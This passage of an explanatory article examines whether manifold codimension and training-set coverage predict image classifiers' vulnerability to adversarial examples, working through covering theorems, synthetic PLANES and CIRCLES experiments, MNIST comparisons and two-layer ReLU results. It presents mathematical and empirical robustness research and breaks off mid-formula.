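# Manifold coverage and codimension as predictors of adversarial vulnerability

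## What is a data manifold, and what counts as an adversarial example near one?

Image classifiers are programs, today mostly neural networks, that take in the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong, usually by too little for a person to notice. Researchers still disagree about why such inputs exist. One explanation is that the pictures in a training set lie on a thin surface inside the much larger space of all possible pictures, and a network learns the right labels on that surface but not just beside it. If so, a network's vulnerability should depend on codimension, which is the number of directions that lead off the surface, and coverage, which is how densely the training pictures fill the surface and its surroundings.

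### Pictures as points

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The dimension of this space is called the ambient dimension, d.

Hardly any points in that space are recognisable pictures, and 3,072 numbers drawn at random produce coloured static. Photographs vary in far more limited ways, such as when the animal turns its head, the light changes or the camera moves back. The manifold hypothesis is that real data therefore lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat at close range. The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally.

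A road on a flat map is a simple example of a manifold. The map has d = 2 dimensions, but the road has only k = 1, because the distance along it is enough to fix a position. At any point on the road, the tangent direction runs along it and the normal direction leaves it at a right angle. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent normal directions, which here is 1. A bent wire in a room also has k = 1, but the room has d = 3, so the codimension is 2.

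Suppose thirty numbers were enough to describe how the photographs near a given CIFAR-10 image vary. (Thirty is illustrative; estimating k from real data is a separate problem.) The image would then have 30 tangent directions and 3,042 normal ones. A small step in a tangent direction gives another plausible photograph, while a step in a normal direction gives a picture no camera would have produced, such as the original image under a faint pattern of noise.

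### Small changes, large errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network assign a given wrong label l to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact search is too hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. With it, they found a nearly invisible change that worked for every image they tried on every network they studied.

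Szegedy and colleagues' results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how much the direction of a change matters. One small network misread only 1.64% of the test digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. They described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds. They also found that some of the altered images fooled other networks, including networks trained on a completely separate set of digit images. This fits an explanation based on the data but doesn't prove it, since networks trained in similar ways may share faults for other reasons.

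A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞, which lets each colour value change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps.

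These budgets set different limits. An attacker who spends the whole L∞ allowance on all 3,072 coordinates moves the image by 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, in L2, which is more than three times the L2 budget. So "near the manifold" is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

In standard training an optimiser adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where y is the correct label of x and the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a contest between two optimisations:

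minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack, which they approximated by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts somewhere within the budget, computes which way to shift each pixel to raise the loss, takes a step that way, pulls the result back if it has left the budget, and repeats. The outer minimisation then trains the network on the attacked pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that Szegedy's slower search had required too much computation to run inside a training loop.

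The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the fraction of data points that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of practical size, and with the usual norms the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead attack each test image and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. Because an attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

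The bound can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the gradients that PGD follows round to zero, so the attack fails. To address such failures, Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one uses no gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack nearly always found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences.

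RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to everyone's models. The gap between the two kinds of training is stark there:

| CIFAR-10 classifier, L∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked entry, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

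Mądry and colleagues had themselves reported 46%. Tailored attacks still push some entries below their AutoAttack figure, from 75.28% to 73.10% for the runner-up and from 18.50% to 7.40% for one much weaker defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the 98 robust models on this leaderboard were also less accurate on clean images than standard models of the same or a similar architecture, by 7.59 percentage points on average.

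Most tests of the geometric explanation compare some property of the data or the network with robust accuracy. If robust accuracy was measured with a weak attack, the comparison may only show which networks are hard for that attack to fool.

### The tube around the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives each class i its own manifold Mᵢ and defines the data manifold M as the union of these manifolds. The tube is the set of all points within ε of M. A point within ε of Mᵢ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it any label other than i, and a classifier is robust only if it labels every point in the tube correctly.

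This definition is stricter than a leaderboard can check. AutoAttack searches around the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, while the attacker in this definition may start from any point on the manifold. The definition also includes misclassified points on the manifold itself. Because such points occur, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rejects the off-manifold account as a full explanation.

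The distance between classes determines how large a perturbation a classifier can withstand. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest points on M include points from two or more classes. For two parallel lines, it is the line midway between them. For two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, under the L2 norm, it is the circle with radius 2. The distance from M to the decision axis is the half-separation r, which is half the smallest gap between two classes. For the two circles the gap is 2, so r = 1. If ε is smaller than r, the decision axis is a boundary that classifies the whole tube correctly. So under these definitions a robust classifier always exists, and adversarial examples result from a failure to find it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore treat robustness as a generalisation problem.

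The search is hard because the tube has the full dimension of the space, which is higher than the manifold's. A road drawn as an ideal line has length but no area, while the ground within one metre of it forms a strip two metres wide, which has an area. Similarly, the points within a fixed distance of the wire in the room form a solid cylinder. This holds in general because the tube contains a full d-dimensional ball of radius ε around every point of M, including the normal directions. For CIFAR-10, the tube is 3,072-dimensional, but the surface it surrounds may need only a few dozen coordinates, and clean training pictures all come from that surface.

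A toy example shows how a classifier can be right on every data point and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Let class A occupy the stretch from −2 to −1 on a line and class B the stretch from 1 to 2, so that r = 1, and add m further axes on which every data point has the value zero. Consider the classifier that sums all m + 1 coordinates and answers A if the sum is negative and B if it is positive. The L2 distance from the edge of class A to the decision boundary is 1/√(m + 1), which is 0.71 for one extra axis and 0.018 for 3,000. Tiny changes along each of the unused axes add up to a wrong answer. Clean data cannot rule this classifier out, because it classifies them all correctly, but other classifiers fit the same data equally well. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training produces anything like it.

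### What has to be true of the data

This picture requires that class manifolds do not touch. If two met, r would be zero and no budget would be small enough. Brown and colleagues (2022) provide some support for separation in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, which tested common image datasets and concluded that they lie on several disconnected pieces. According to the summary in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), images of one class seem to share a piece, and different classes have different ones. A finite dataset cannot prove that classes are separate, because the rare ambiguous image that would join two of them may be missing from it. Brown and colleagues also found that the estimated intrinsic dimension varied from class to class, so a dataset may have no single codimension.

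Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also assume that labels are free of noise, so every point has a definite label, unlike earlier analyses in which some labels are uncertain even for the best possible classifier. This assumption excludes, for example, a blurred photograph that half of all people call a dog and half call a cat.

The least secure requirement is that a person would give the same label throughout the tube. Benchmark designers choose ε so that this should hold, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) found that it sometimes fails. The paper's network, the highest-ranked entry in the table above, got 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong under attack. People shown those attacked images did 25% worse than on the clean originals. Using people's answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid,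 meaning that the attack had spoiled the picture itself. Even if people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%. This matters little for a standard network with a robust accuracy of zero, but a fair part of the best networks' remaining errors may be due to invalid images.

### Two predictions

This geometry implies that, with k held fixed, higher codimension should make a network more vulnerable, because an attacker has more normal directions in which to leave the manifold and, as in the toy calculation, can combine them. Sparser training data should also make it more vulnerable. Adversarial training corrects a network only within ε of the training pictures, and where those pictures lie far apart, parts of the tube fall outside all of the corrected balls. Coverage also depends on codimension, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the covered share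 of the tube shrinks as codimension grows.

Both predictions depend on the classification algorithm as well as the data. The same paper reports that some algorithms are less sensitive to codimension than others, so the same training points can yield a vulnerable classifier with one algorithm and a robust one with another.

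## How are coverage and codimension defined, and what do the theorems prove?

Both predictions come from theorems by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell about how much of the surrounding space a finite training set can cover. The theorems write codimension as d − k. Coverage needs a more careful definition, because a training set can cover the whole data manifold and still leave most of the tube around it uncovered.

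### Covering the manifold and covering the tube

A δ-cover of a manifold M is a finite set of samples such that every point of M lies within δ of at least one of them. The covering radius of a training set is the smallest δ for which the set is a δ-cover of M. Tube coverage is the fraction of the tube's volume that lies within ε of some training point.

Suppose again that a straight road has a strip reaching one metre to either side, with a sample every two metres along the road. Every point of the road is within one metre of a sample, so the samples are a 1-cover. But the discs of radius one metre around the samples fill only π/4 of the strip, or 79%, and miss the corners between neighbouring discs. For a straight wire in a room, with the same proportions, the balls fill 67% of the surrounding cylinder. For a line in 101-dimensional space, where the codimension is 100, they fill about 12%.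 The samples cover the line itself equally well in all three cases.

Reznikov and Saff (2015) explain in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* that any N points on a k-dimensional manifold have a covering radius of at least C/N^(1/k), where C depends only on the manifold. This is because N balls of radius ρ have a combined k-dimensional volume of roughly N·ρ^k, which must be at least the volume of the manifold to cover it. Breger, Ehler and Gräf (2016) prove in *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* that certain carefully placed points achieve this rate. Random sampling needs slightly more points, on the order of δ^(−k) · log(1/δ) for a δ-cover, compared with δ^(−k) for the best arrangement.

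The covering radius depends on the point farthest from its nearest sample, so rare data can dominate it. Reznikov and Saff give the example of a space made of the interval from 0 to 1 and one isolated point at 2. If all the random samples fall in the interval, the covering radius never drops below 1, however many samples one draws. Similarly, if a training set lacks one unusual kind of photograph, adding more photographs of other kinds may not reduce its covering radius.

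### Theorem 3: two learners and the samples they need

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two ways of turning training samples into a classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training sample. The other is an idealised form of adversarial training, which *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) defines formally. This learner correctly labels every point within r of each training sample, where r is half the distance between the classes, with no guarantee elsewhere. The assumption is generous to adversarial training, which in practice corrects a network only within a smaller distance ε.

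Theorem 3 proves that, if the training set is a δ-cover, the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on the whole tube when δ ≤ 2(r − ε), and the ball learner is when δ ≤ r − ε.

1. By the definition of the tube, some point p of Mᵢ lies within ε of q.
2. By the definition of a δ-cover, some sample x lies within δ of p. It belongs to class i, because every other class is at least 2r away from p and δ is less than 2r.
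3. So x is at most ε + δ from q.
4. Any sample of another class is at least 2r from p, and therefore at least 2r − ε from q.

The nearest-neighbour classifier classifies q correctly if a sample from the correct class is nearer than every sample from the wrong class. This holds if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, or δ ≤ 2(r − ε), although a tie is possible at equality. The ball learner classifies q correctly if q falls inside the ball around x, so it needs ε + δ ≤ r. For the concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, where r = 1, nearest neighbours need a 1-cover at a budget of ε = 0.5, and the ball learner needs a 0.5-cover.

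Neither condition contains d or d − k. Both learners can be correct on the whole tube in any codimension if the samples are dense enough on the manifold. The required density depends on k. Nearest neighbours need fewer samples because each sample's label covers its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other sample. When the samples are dense, these cells are long in the normal directions and narrow in the tangent ones, whereas a ball reaches equally far in every direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later trained networks on Voronoi cells instead of balls.

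The theorem also requires ε < r. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2023) points out that an attacker with a large enough budget can submit a real data point from another class. It proposes confining the attacker to the part of the ball inside the sample's Voronoi cell. Theorem 3 holds for any of the usual norms, but Theorems 4 to 6 use only L2, so they do not apply directly to the L∞ budget that most leaderboard results use.

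### Theorem 4: an exponential gap on flat manifolds

The conditions in Theorem 3 are sufficient, and on some manifolds a sparser training set would do. To show that the gap between the learners can be real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two parallel flat pieces of dimension k at a distance of 2, so that r = 1. On a flat piece the step from q to p is at right angles to the step from p to x. Pythagoras then gives a distance from q to x of at most √(ε² + δ²), which is less than ε + δ. The two requirements become

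nearest neighbours: √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 2 − ε, so δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

ball learner: √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, so δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

On these flat pieces the limits are also necessary, because a sparser cover can leave a point that the learner gets wrong. The two learners' limits on δ differ by a factor of 2/√(1 + ε). The number of samples in a δ-cover grows as 1/δ^k, so the ball learner needs [2/√(1 + ε)]^k times as many samples, which is at least 2^(k/2) because ε is at most 1. With ε = 0.5, the ratio is 2.7 for k = 2 and about 211,000 for k = 25. The 2019 version of the theorem claims only that the ratio grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2), up to a constant, which is safer because the constants in the two sample counts may not cancel exactly on a piece of finite size.

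The ratio depends only on k and ε, so it is just as large in codimension 1, even though Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this result as an inefficiency of adversarial training in high codimension.

### Theorem 5: tube coverage shrinks as codimension grows

Codimension does appear in Theorem 5, which bounds tube coverage for n training samples:

tube coverage ≤ π^(k/2) × [Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × ε^k × n / vol(M)

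Here vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold (length for a curve, area for a surface), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m. For large codimension, the first two factors are roughly (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), so with n fixed, the bound approaches zero as codimension grows.

The proof divides the volume of the n balls of radius ε by the volume of the tube around M. The balls have at most n times the volume of a single d-dimensional ball, with equality if none of them overlap. To bound the tube's volume from below, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell place a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε in the normal directions at every point of M and add up the volumes. They require ε to be small enough that the tube does not intersect itself. This gives a valid lower bound for flat manifolds. For curved ones, the paper asserts the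 bound without proof, and it can fail slightly. For example, in three dimensions, the tube around a closed surface shaped like a pretzel with two holes is a little smaller than the bound. It seems best to read the theorem as exact for flat data and approximate for curved data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a synthetic dataset called PLANES on which the formula is easy to work out. It has two 20 × 20 squares, one per class, 2 apart, so k = 2, r = 1 and the total area is 800. The remaining coordinates are zero, and adding more of them raises the codimension without changing anything else. The training samples sit at the corners of a regular grid with spacing √2 ≈ 1.41. The centre of each grid cell is exactly 1 from the nearest sample, which makes the grid a 1-cover. A side of length 20 has room for 15 grid points, so each square holds 225 samples, for a total of 450.

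With k = 2, the gamma functions reduce to 2/d and the bound becomes 2πε²n/(800d). For ε = 1 and n = 450, the bound is about 3.5/d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used two denser grids, for which it is about 13/d and 51/d.

| Samples | Covering radius δ | Codimension 10 | Codimension 100 | Codimension 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 29% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | no limit | 13% | 2.6% |
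| 6,498 | 0.25 | no limit | 50% | 10% |

The percentages are upper limits on tube coverage at ε = 1, and "no limit" means the formula gives more than 100%. Within each row, the samples cover the squares equally well at all three codimensions.

The drop occurs because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a random point of the tube is nearly as far from the square as the tube allows. A sample covers a point at distance s from the square only if the sample lies within √(1 − s²) of the spot on the square closest to that point. For random tube points, the average of s² is (d − k)/(d − k + 2). The sample must therefore typically lie within about 0.41 of that spot at codimension 10, 0.14 at codimension 100 and 0.06 at codimension 500, while the grid points are 1.41 apart.

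Shrinking the budget does not change the bound if the grid is only as fine as the budget requires. If a regular grid on a flat square forms a δ-cover and the tube also has radius δ, then δ and the side length cancel, so the bound depends only on k and d.

### Theorem 6: how many balls would fill the tube?

Theorem 6 turns the calculation around. For a flat k-dimensional cube with side s, it gives the least number of balls of radius 1 that could cover the whole tube of radius 1:

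n ≥ π^(−k/2) × [Γ(d/2 + 1) / Γ((d − k)/2 + 1)] × s^k

This grows roughly as (d − k)^(k/2). One PLANES square needs at least 760 balls at codimension 10, about 6,500 at codimension 100 and about 32,000 at codimension 500. Covering the square itself takes at most 225 samples at any codimension.

The theorem allows the balls to be centred off the square, but training samples lie on it, and no finite number of balls centred there is enough. The point exactly 1 above a spot p in the square is within 1 of p and no other point of the square, so every spot would need its own sample. On flat data, tube coverage at radius ε can therefore approach 100% but never reach it, even in codimension 1.

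Khoury and Hadfield-Menell liken Theorem 6 to a statistical result from the same year. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a simple model with Gaussian data and finds that, for an L∞ budget of constant size, robust classification takes about √d times as many samples as ordinary classification. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55. The Gaussian lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, but Theorem 6 applies only to learners that rely on balls, because it counts balls. Gaussian data also fill the whole space, so their codimension is zero and the need for extra samples comes from the ambient dimension.

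### What a slightly larger ball would cover

Theorem 3 guarantees correctness on the whole tube in any codimension, while Theorem 5 shows that the covered share of the tube goes to zero. These results are compatible because the balls around the learner's samples have radius r in Theorem 3 but radius ε in Theorem 5.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do not draw the following consequence, though it needs nothing beyond the right triangle in their proof of Theorem 4. On a flat manifold, away from its edges, every point of the tube lies within √(ε² + δ²) of a sample. Balls of that radius therefore cover the whole tube, and the codimension does not matter. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.25, the radius is √1.0625, or about 1.03. So for the densest PLANES grid at codimension 500, tube coverage is at most 10% with balls of radius 1 and complete with balls 3% larger. (Near an edge the two steps need not be at right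 angles, and the safe radius is ε + δ, or 1.25.)

By the same triangle, balls of radius 1 around the 6,498 samples contain every point within √(1 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.97 of the squares, again away from the edges. A learner that is correct in those balls therefore withstands every attack up to 97% of the full budget, in any codimension. Yet at codimension 500, the tube of radius 0.97 holds only about a ten-millionth of the full tube's volume. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how far an attacker has to go, and near-zero tube coverage does not by itself imply that small perturbations succeed.

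The guaranteed distance is smaller for the sparser grids. With 1,682 samples it is 0.87. With 450 it is zero, because the centre of each grid cell lies on the surface of the nearest balls, so any step off the square from there leaves them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed their test points at exactly those centres, which makes the 450-sample version a worst case for the ball learner at every codimension.

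Whether low tube coverage does any harm depends on what the classifier does just outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that adversarial examples will remain, and will probably be easy to find, if the method "behaves arbitrarily" there. Their ball learner may do so by definition. A neural network, however, computes a continuous function, and its answer cannot change until its score crosses zero. If the score is at least g on the correct side everywhere on the surface of a ball, and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the network remains correct for a further g/L beyond the ball. On the densest PLANES grid, a g/L of 0.03 would be enough to cover the tube. Adversarial training does not guarantee even that much. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did find adversarial examples within the budget when they attacked trained networks on PLANES, but this experimental result does not follow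 from the theorems.

### The cost of intrinsic dimension

The enlarged balls help only if they do not cross the decision axis, which requires √(ε² + δ²) ≤ r. If δ is ten times ε, the radius must also be about ten times ε, and balls of that size may reach into another class. This kind of guarantee therefore needs a small δ, and the number of samples needed to achieve one depends on k.

Halving δ takes about 2^k times as many samples. On PLANES, with k = 2, the two halvings raised the count from 450 to 1,682 and then to 6,498, close to a factor of four each time. At k = 25, one halving takes about 34 million times as many samples. Doubling the training set at that dimension reduces the best possible covering radius by less than 3%, and a thousandfold increase reduces it by about 24%.

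Even a coarse cover can require a very large number of samples in high dimensions. A square with side 2δ needs only a few samples for a δ-cover, but a 25-dimensional cube with the same side needs at least about 35 billion, because a ball of radius δ fills so little of the cube around it. The regular grid that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use would take 5^25 samples, or about 3 × 10^17.

These figures do not depend on codimension. If real images have an intrinsic dimension of 25 or more, a training set of realistic size is unlikely to be dense enough for Theorem 3, even with a codimension of one, unless the classes are very far apart. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network may still be robust without dense samples, for example if its decision boundary is smooth and happens to be correct between the samples.

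### Could a network represent the robust boundary?

The theorems so far concern samples, but the model matters too, because a network must be large enough to represent a decision boundary that avoids the tubes. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have decision boundaries made of straight pieces. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, a triangle is enough to separate the two circles with radii 1 and 3, but withstanding perturbations of 0.9 takes a polygon with at least 8 sides, and withstanding 0.99 takes at least 23.

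Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied the same question for general data. If two classes A and B lie at least 2r apart, the function

f(x) = [dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)] / [dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)]

is positive everywhere within a distance less than r of A, negative everywhere within a distance less than r of B, and changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. So a robust classifier can also be smooth, but a network may have to be enormous to imitate this one. To be correct in balls around N training points, a network needs only about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the balls are less than half as wide as the half-separation. To be robust on new data as well, it can need a number of parameters that is exponential in d.

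Their proof of this places points on a regular grid in a hyperplane, gives each an arbitrary label, and moves each a tiny distance to one side of the hyperplane or the other according to its label. A flat boundary can then classify every point correctly using only the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. This single extra direction makes the flat boundary extremely vulnerable, because an attacker can erase the offset with a tiny perturbation. A robust network has to learn the arbitrary pattern of labels on the grid instead.

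For data on a k-dimensional manifold, Li and colleagues show that a network whose size is roughly exponential in k is enough, and that in the worst case an exponential size is also necessary. They conjecture that robust accuracy drops so much on test data because of limited expressive power, more than any fault of the training algorithms. The manifold result gives this conjecture only limited support. The sufficient size covers only attacks that stay on the manifold, which excludes the normal directions that the codimension argument depends on, and its exponent also contains a factor of log d. The necessary size grows exponentially only if the L∞ gap between classes is below √(k/d). For k = 25 and d = 3,072, this threshold is about 0.09 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the bound does not require an exponentially large network for classes further apart than this.

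## Does high codimension make a trained network vulnerable?

The covering theorems do not determine how a trained network behaves in the parts of the tube its training points do not cover. A linear classifier's behavior there is easy to work out by hand and depends on weights that standard training never changes.

### Unused weights in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input coordinate by a weight and adding up the products and a constant, then classifies the input by the sign of the score. If the data lie on a flat k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, we can rotate the axes so that all d − k normal coordinates of every data point are zero. The normal weights then multiply only zeros, so they have no effect on the score of any training point or on the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it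 leaves the normal weights at their random starting values.

An attacker can still use them. If w is the vector of normal weights, a perturbation of length s along w changes the score by s‖w‖. If each normal weight has a typical size σ, then ‖w‖ is about σ√(d − k). Call the distance of a point's score from zero its margin. The perturbation needed to change the label is then

L2 perturbation ≈ margin / (σ√(d − k))

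With a margin of 1 and σ = 0.1, this value is 1 at codimension 100 and 0.2 at codimension 2,500. The earlier toy classifier that summed all its coordinates corresponds to σ = 1.

In practice, standard initialisation draws smaller weights for larger inputs, with σ = 1/√d. Then ‖w‖ is about √((d − k)/d), which never exceeds 1, so the necessary L2 perturbation stays at 1 or slightly more in any codimension. The necessary L∞ perturbation still shrinks as codimension grows. An attacker who shifts every normal coordinate by ε changes the score by about εσ(d − k), so with σ = 1/√d and a small k, the necessary ε is about 1/√d. That is 0.1 at codimension 100 and 0.02 at codimension 2,500.

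Random noise does much less harm than the attack, because its effects on the many coordinates mostly cancel. Noise of length s in the normal directions changes the score by only about sσ, compared with sσ√(d − k) for the attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result for an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation in that subspace that changes the label is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the whole space. For CIFAR-10, this factor is about 55 when m = 1, which amounts to random noise, but only 10 when m is 1% of d.

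The result also holds for curved decision boundaries if their curvature is small enough. When m is 1% of d, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of deep networks, which suggests that real decision boundaries are fairly flat near the data.

If a CIFAR-10 image had 30 tangent directions, and these were random relative to the decision boundary, an attack along the surface would need about 10 times the shortest perturbation. An attack confined to the normal directions would need only 0.5% more than the shortest. This gap would arise by chance alone. But the tangent directions are not random relative to a trained network's boundary, because training fits the boundary to class differences that lie along the surface. The factor √(d/m) also compares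 two attacks on the same classifier, so it does not show that the shortest perturbation shrinks as d grows.

### Circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of codimension on networks trained on two synthetic datasets. PLANES consists of the two parallel squares, and CIRCLES of the two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each circle. They could raise the codimension of either dataset by adding coordinates, without changing the shape of the data. They attacked the networks with L2 versions of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps. They averaged their results over 20 retrainings.

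With standard training on CIRCLES, average robustness fell steadily as codimension rose, under both attacks. The result also held with a different optimiser. However, because the manifold dimension k is fixed, each added coordinate raises both the ambient dimension and the codimension by one, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled nearly all of the same adversarial examples at every codimension. This is a weak test, because the attacks targeted the networks instead. On CIRCLES, however, Theorem 3 also covers attacks aimed at the nearest-neighbour classifier. With 1,000 random points on the larger circle, every point of that circle is typically within 0.1 of a sample, and the theorem then guarantees correct answers under any attack of size up to about 0.95, whatever the codimension.

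Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on PLANES with a budget of 1. They still found adversarial examples within that budget, and as codimension rose, they found ones with smaller perturbations. Increasing the training set from 450 samples to 1,682 and then 6,498 made the networks more robust, particularly at low codimension. But even with 6,498 samples, the networks were less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

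They take this as support for their covering theorems, but uncovered volume may not be the main cause of the vulnerability. By the right-triangle argument, a network that was correct everywhere in its training balls would withstand attacks of up to 0.87 with 1,682 samples and 0.97 with 6,498, at any codimension. If a shorter attack succeeds away from the edges of the squares, the network must be wrong inside one of its training balls. This would be a failure of optimisation, which the experiment does not distinguish from a failure of coverage. The training budget also made the task unusually hard. It equals half the distance between the two squares, so the tubes around them touch and leave no room for a boundary.

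The layout also favours nearest neighbours. The description of PLANES suggests that the two grids sit directly opposite each other. If so, every sample has a mirror image in the other class, and the nearest-neighbour boundary is the plane midway between the squares, however few samples there are. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how many samples nearest neighbours would need on less regular data.

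### Nearest neighbours on MNIST

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained for an L∞ budget of 0.3. They tested both classifiers on images produced by attacking the network. The two did about equally well up to ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of the images right, while the network got none right.

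The 78% measures only how well nearest neighbours classify images made to fool a different model. It cannot be a robust accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so its robust accuracy is at most the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack for nearest neighbours. It repeatedly finds the closest training images, then moves the input away from those of the correct class and towards those of other classes. The attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier, but the adversarially trained network's answers did not change. Some of the altered images had started to look like other digits. The network labelled one 0 with a confidence of 0.91, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think most people would read it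 as an 8. They argue that nearest neighbours may be closer to human judgement in such cases, but they show only four examples.

The synthetic results do not fully carry over to MNIST. Theorem 3's robustness guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers holds only when the samples are dense. Dense sampling is easy when the data has one or two intrinsic dimensions, but it is harder for MNIST because several estimates put its intrinsic dimension at around 14.

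### Starting weights in two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the unused-weight mechanism also operates in a simple neural network. The network has a layer of h hidden ReLU units, each acting on a weighted sum of the inputs, and a second layer that combines their outputs with fixed weights of ±1/√h. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, and the data lie exactly on a k-dimensional linear subspace.

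Each unit's weight vector has a part along the subspace and a normal part. As in the linear classifier, the training data have no normal component, so the normal parts keep their starting values. With high probability, the gradient of the output in the normal directions is then at least

√(a/h) × √((d − k)/(2d))

where a is the number of active units, those whose weighted sum is not negative. If half the units are active and k is much smaller than d, this is about 0.5. If the gradient stayed at that value, a perturbation of length 2 would be enough to cancel an output of 1. A picture with 3,072 coordinates of size 1 has a length of 55, so that would be a small change.

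A large gradient at a data point does not prove that a step along it changes the label, because other units may switch on or off during the step. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct an explicit perturbation. They add the normal parts of the weight vectors of all units that favour the wrong label and subtract those of all units that favour the right one. In high codimension the random normal parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step in this direction raises the input of the units that favour the wrong label without raising the input of the others. The direction depends only on the point's predicted label, which decides its sign, so the same pattern, added or subtracted at a suitable strength, can change the label of any point on the subspace that activates enough units.

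The guaranteed length of this perturbation is at most

8√2 × |output| × (h/a′) × √(d/(d − k))

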